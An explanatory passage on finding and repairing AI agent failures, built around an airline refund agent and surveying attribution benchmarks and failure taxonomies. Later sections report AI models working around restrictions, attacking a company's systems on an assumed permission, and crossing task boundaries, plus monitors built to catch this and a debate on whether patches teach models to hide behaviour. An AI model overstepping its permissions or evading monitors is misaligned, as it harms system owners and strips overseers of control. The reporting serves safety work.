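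Finally, the team releases the new version to a few customers. If the airline gets 40 refund requests a day on rescheduled flights, a version with 5% of the traffic handles two a day and would take a month to handle 60. The team could instead give the new version all requests of this kind for a few days, with a person approving each amount before the agent pays it.

### How hard it is to find the deciding step

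This refund was an easy case, with eight steps and a clear rule for the right amount. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, Who&When, to test whether models can find the decisive step in harder cases. In the paper, a step is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the rest of the run proceed correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. In the refund, correcting either step 5 or step 7 would have been enough, so the decisive step is step 5.

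Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on research questions. An algorithm put together the teams behind 126 of the failures, whose logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from one carefully built team of five agents, with logs of up to 130 steps. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

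The study then had GPT-4o look for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time. On the short logs, reading everything at once found the right step less often than random guessing would have. On the longest logs, all three methods had close to zero accuracy.

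Results have improved a lot since then. The table shows how often each method named the exact step.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, GPT-4o (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| FALAT (June 2026) | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT (August 2026) | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| DAAF (September 2026) | 48.0% | 25.9% |

The best of these results comes from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its filter, DuoTrace, learns what successful runs look like and selects the 20% of steps that look most unusual. It passes these and their neighbouring steps to CORRECT, an existing method that uses a language model to identify the agent and step that caused the failure. Together, DuoTrace and CORRECT identified the right agent in 72.3% of all cases and the right step in 50.0%. GPT-5 reading the logs without the filter identified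 the right step in only 16.3%.

The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. There are only 58 long logs, so each log accounts for 1.7 percentage points of a score. When *DAAF* (2026) ran the old step-by-step method in its own setup, that method scored 24.1% on the long logs, one correct log fewer than the new method. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that published scores may not be comparable, since some count an answer as correct only if it names the right agent as well as the right step.

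A method that misses the exact step can still narrow the search. *FALAT* (2026) came within five steps of the correct step in up to 53.4% of the long logs, which could reduce a search through 100 steps to 11. Totals over many failures are more reliable than single verdicts. In the original study, all three methods correctly identified which of the team's five agents caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual cases.

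Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, tested runs closer to the airline's. They labelled 400 failed customer service runs from τ²-Bench, which averaged 29 steps. Their method found the exact step in 52.75% of these, hardly more than the 52.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple prompt. On coding runs of about 120 steps, their method found it in 24.4% and Gemini in 17.4%.

This is difficult partly because failed runs contain many other mistakes. Qi and colleagues examined 50 failures from earlier benchmarks and found an average of 7.6 errors in each, only one of which was critical. The agent later repaired 62% of the others. A reader who stops at the first error will therefore often blame a step that did no lasting harm.

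People do not always agree on where an agent failed. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators working separately all picked the same point of failure in 74% of cases, and at least two agreed in 96%. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous, and proposes a method that does not need them.

Some failures have no deciding step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs on airline and retail tasks to find the first database change after which the agent could no longer reach the correct result. Only 11% of the failures had such a change, though the share was almost 40% on the airline tasks. In most of the rest, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, and the failure was labeled at the point where it stopped.

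As a result, a rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures with a confirmed deciding step, the same rule did little better than chance. An accuracy figure for this kind of tool therefore means little without the score of such a rule for comparison. The replay method would also name step 7 in the refund case, because the agent cannot take back a payment. Step 7 is useful for deciding where to put a block, but step 5 is more useful for finding the cause.

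### Classifying failures

A shared list of failure types lets a team count how often each type occurs and send each failure to the right people. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents such a list, called MAST, developed from the records of seven systems. It has 14 types in three groups: faults in how people specified or designed the system, breakdowns between agents, and failures to check the result properly. Human annotators using MAST agreed closely, with a score of 0.88 where 1 is perfect agreement, and a model that applied it was 94% accurate. The full dataset has 1,642 traces.

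The airline has a single agent, so it would mostly use the first and third groups. The wrong refund belongs in the first because the prompt contradicted the fare rules. Cemri and colleagues found that one workflow change raised the success rate by 9.4% in the systems they studied, but they concluded that reliability often requires more than isolated fixes.

The benchmark *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find every error in a trace and name its type. Its 148 traces, in OpenTelemetry's format, come from research and software repair tasks and contain 841 errors. Each trace took a person 30 to 40 minutes to label. About 42% of the errors were badly formatted output or ignored instructions. Outside services rarely failed, but Deshpande and colleagues warn that such failures can be catastrophic.

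The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and the type of a failure only 11% of the time (18% on research tasks and 5% on software tasks). The length of the traces was part of the problem. The research traces averaged almost 290,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process the software traces at all.

Splitting up the trace makes a model's error reports much more accurate. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 grade each span separately and added checks on the whole run for problems such as repeated tool calls. Of the errors this system reported, 61.6% on research tasks and 63.8% on software tasks had both the right location and the right type. When the same model read whole traces, the figures were 14.6% and 1.4%. These percentages do not measure how many errors each system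 missed. The researchers work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation tools.

### From the step to the cause

A team that knows which step went wrong still has to decide what to edit. For the wrong refund, the team could have changed the prompt, the wording of the fare rules tool, or the code that accepts refund commands. Changing one of these at a time and rerunning the agent can show which change affects the result.

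Anthropic used this technique on its 2026 security incidents. When researchers restarted Claude Opus 4.7 from points in its attack on a company it knew to be real, it acted against the company's system in about 69% of runs. Adding a document showing that the company was a real, long-established business barely changed this rate. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model had wrongly assumed that it had permission, so a fix that only made it better at recognising real companies would not have addressed the cause.

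To test whether diagnosing failures improves results, Qi and colleagues turned the diagnosis of each failed run into written advice and had the agent try the same task again. Success on the airline tasks rose from 78% to 90%. Part of that gain may be luck, since an agent that fails a task once may pass it on a second try without advice.

They then gave the agent advice from one set of tasks and tested it on others. The gain shrank to six points, from 78.8% to 84.8%, a difference of only two tasks in a set this size. Advice from a simpler diagnostic method had raised success on the original tasks to 88%, but lowered it by three points on the new ones. A repair that fixes the failure that prompted it can therefore have no effect on other tasks, or even make the agent worse at them.

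### OpenAI's paused model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the whole sequence for a much more capable agent. The company had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When a limited group of staff began to use it under monitoring, it sometimes worked around restrictions to finish its tasks. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured this behaviour.

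OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained it to do better. Its earlier controls had mostly judged one action at a time, but actions that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it unfolds and can pause the session and alert the user.

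To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small number of earlier cases of the model misbehaving. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious case of the model getting around the safeguards.

OpenAI gives no numbers for the replay, and acknowledges that the model may not have attempted the same thing again, because of randomness and imperfectly reconstructed settings. If a safeguard doesn't trigger in a replay, the model may have behaved well that time. The airline would have the same difficulty with its wrong refund, since the faulty version gets the refund right in 30% of runs.

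### Anthropic's replicas of its incidents

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release testing did not anticipate the security incidents. It had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. It has since built replicas with these features and added them to its standard pre-release tests.

Claude Mythos 5, the model from the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs in the main replica. Of two later models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The 150 runs leave little doubt that the later models do better than Mythos 5, but they are not enough to tell which of the two is safer.

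Anthropic warns against reading these figures as rates for real use. An automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise outside a test. The two later models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. They might act differently in a real system, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in the original incident.

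The company also tested for the same tendency in ordinary programming work, using tasks that the model could not complete without crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 70%, although it had taken severely harmful actions in only 27% of runs in the security replica. A model's score on a replica of one incident is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in a different setting.

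Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but it did find a likely contributor. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. The other version did slightly worse on safety tests, though within the usual variation between runs, and Anthropic released it because staff found it more pleasant to use. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake. In a later experiment, training with more of these tasks made the model less prone to explain away evidence that it should stop.

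### The dispute over patching

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing its model and publishing what had happened, but argued that it had not fixed the main fault. Mowshowitz thinks the model put finishing its task above its instructions and what the user plainly wanted, and doubts that forgetting instructions explains much of this. Mowshowitz writes that a developer who keeps patching each symptom is "sitting on a time bomb", because a more capable model will find ways around the patches. Training against the observed failures could also teach a model to hide its behaviour instead of changing it.

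OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, and so supports iterative deployment, which means releasing a system in small steps and learning from each one. Limited use revealed the failures while few people had access and the company could still pause the model. OpenAI also reports that better results on tests built from these incidents led to safer behaviour in real use.

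The two positions are closer than they sound. Mowshowitz accepts that iterative deployment can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, and OpenAI changed the model as well as the monitoring. They disagree about whether the change to the model addressed that problem. The published replay can't settle this because it reports what the safeguards caught, not how many attempts the model made.

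Developers who publish results on forbidden actions should report attempts separately from successes, because agents that cause the same immediate harm may attempt it at different rates. For example, one agent might attempt a forbidden action in ten of every 1,000 tasks, with a monitor that stops nine of the ten. Another might attempt it once in 1,000 tasks, with no monitor. Both succeed once in 1,000 tasks, but the first agent's low success rate depends on a monitor that the next model may learn to avoid.

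The objection about hiding applies mainly to developers who train a model on its failures. The airline only edits a prompt, so its model learns nothing from the tests, though Goodhart's law still applies to its prompt writers. Patching at once still makes sense because customers lose money or privacy while the failure continues. But the team shouldn't count the patch as a repair until the agent also passes tests that nobody used to write the patch.

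### Families of tests

The airline can turn one failure into perhaps 30 related tests to find out whether a repair also works in similar cases. In some, the airline has moved the flight by 90, 119 or 120 minutes. In others, the customer insists on a full refund, or the airline has moved only the return leg. The prompt writers see 20 of the tests, and a colleague holds back the other ten.

Another set of tests checks for the same cause in other settings. The cause was a prompt sentence that summarised a rule but left out its limit, so the team looks for other summaries of this kind, such as those for baggage fees and name corrections, and writes tests for them. The pass rates for different repairs might look like this.

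| Version | Original case | Held-back tests | Other summarised rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Adds "a 40-minute change does not waive the fee" | 100% | 55% | 40% |
| Restores the two-hour limit | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Removes all summaries and relies on the fare rules tool | 100% | 97% | 95% |

All three repairs pass the original test. The first is a patch in Mowshowitz's sense, the second repairs this rule, and only the third deals with the habit of summarising rules in the prompt. The third is also the largest change, so it is the most likely to break something else, and running the full test suite matters most for it.

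After 20 failures, the airline would have 600 tests from past failures, more than its original 500 tasks. The team should report the pass rate on these tests separately, because a suite full of old failures no longer resembles a normal day's requests. It should also record which rule each test depends on. If the airline lowers the two-hour limit to one hour, the expected refund for a flight moved by 90 minutes changes from $90 to $140, and an agent that follows the new rule would fail the old test.
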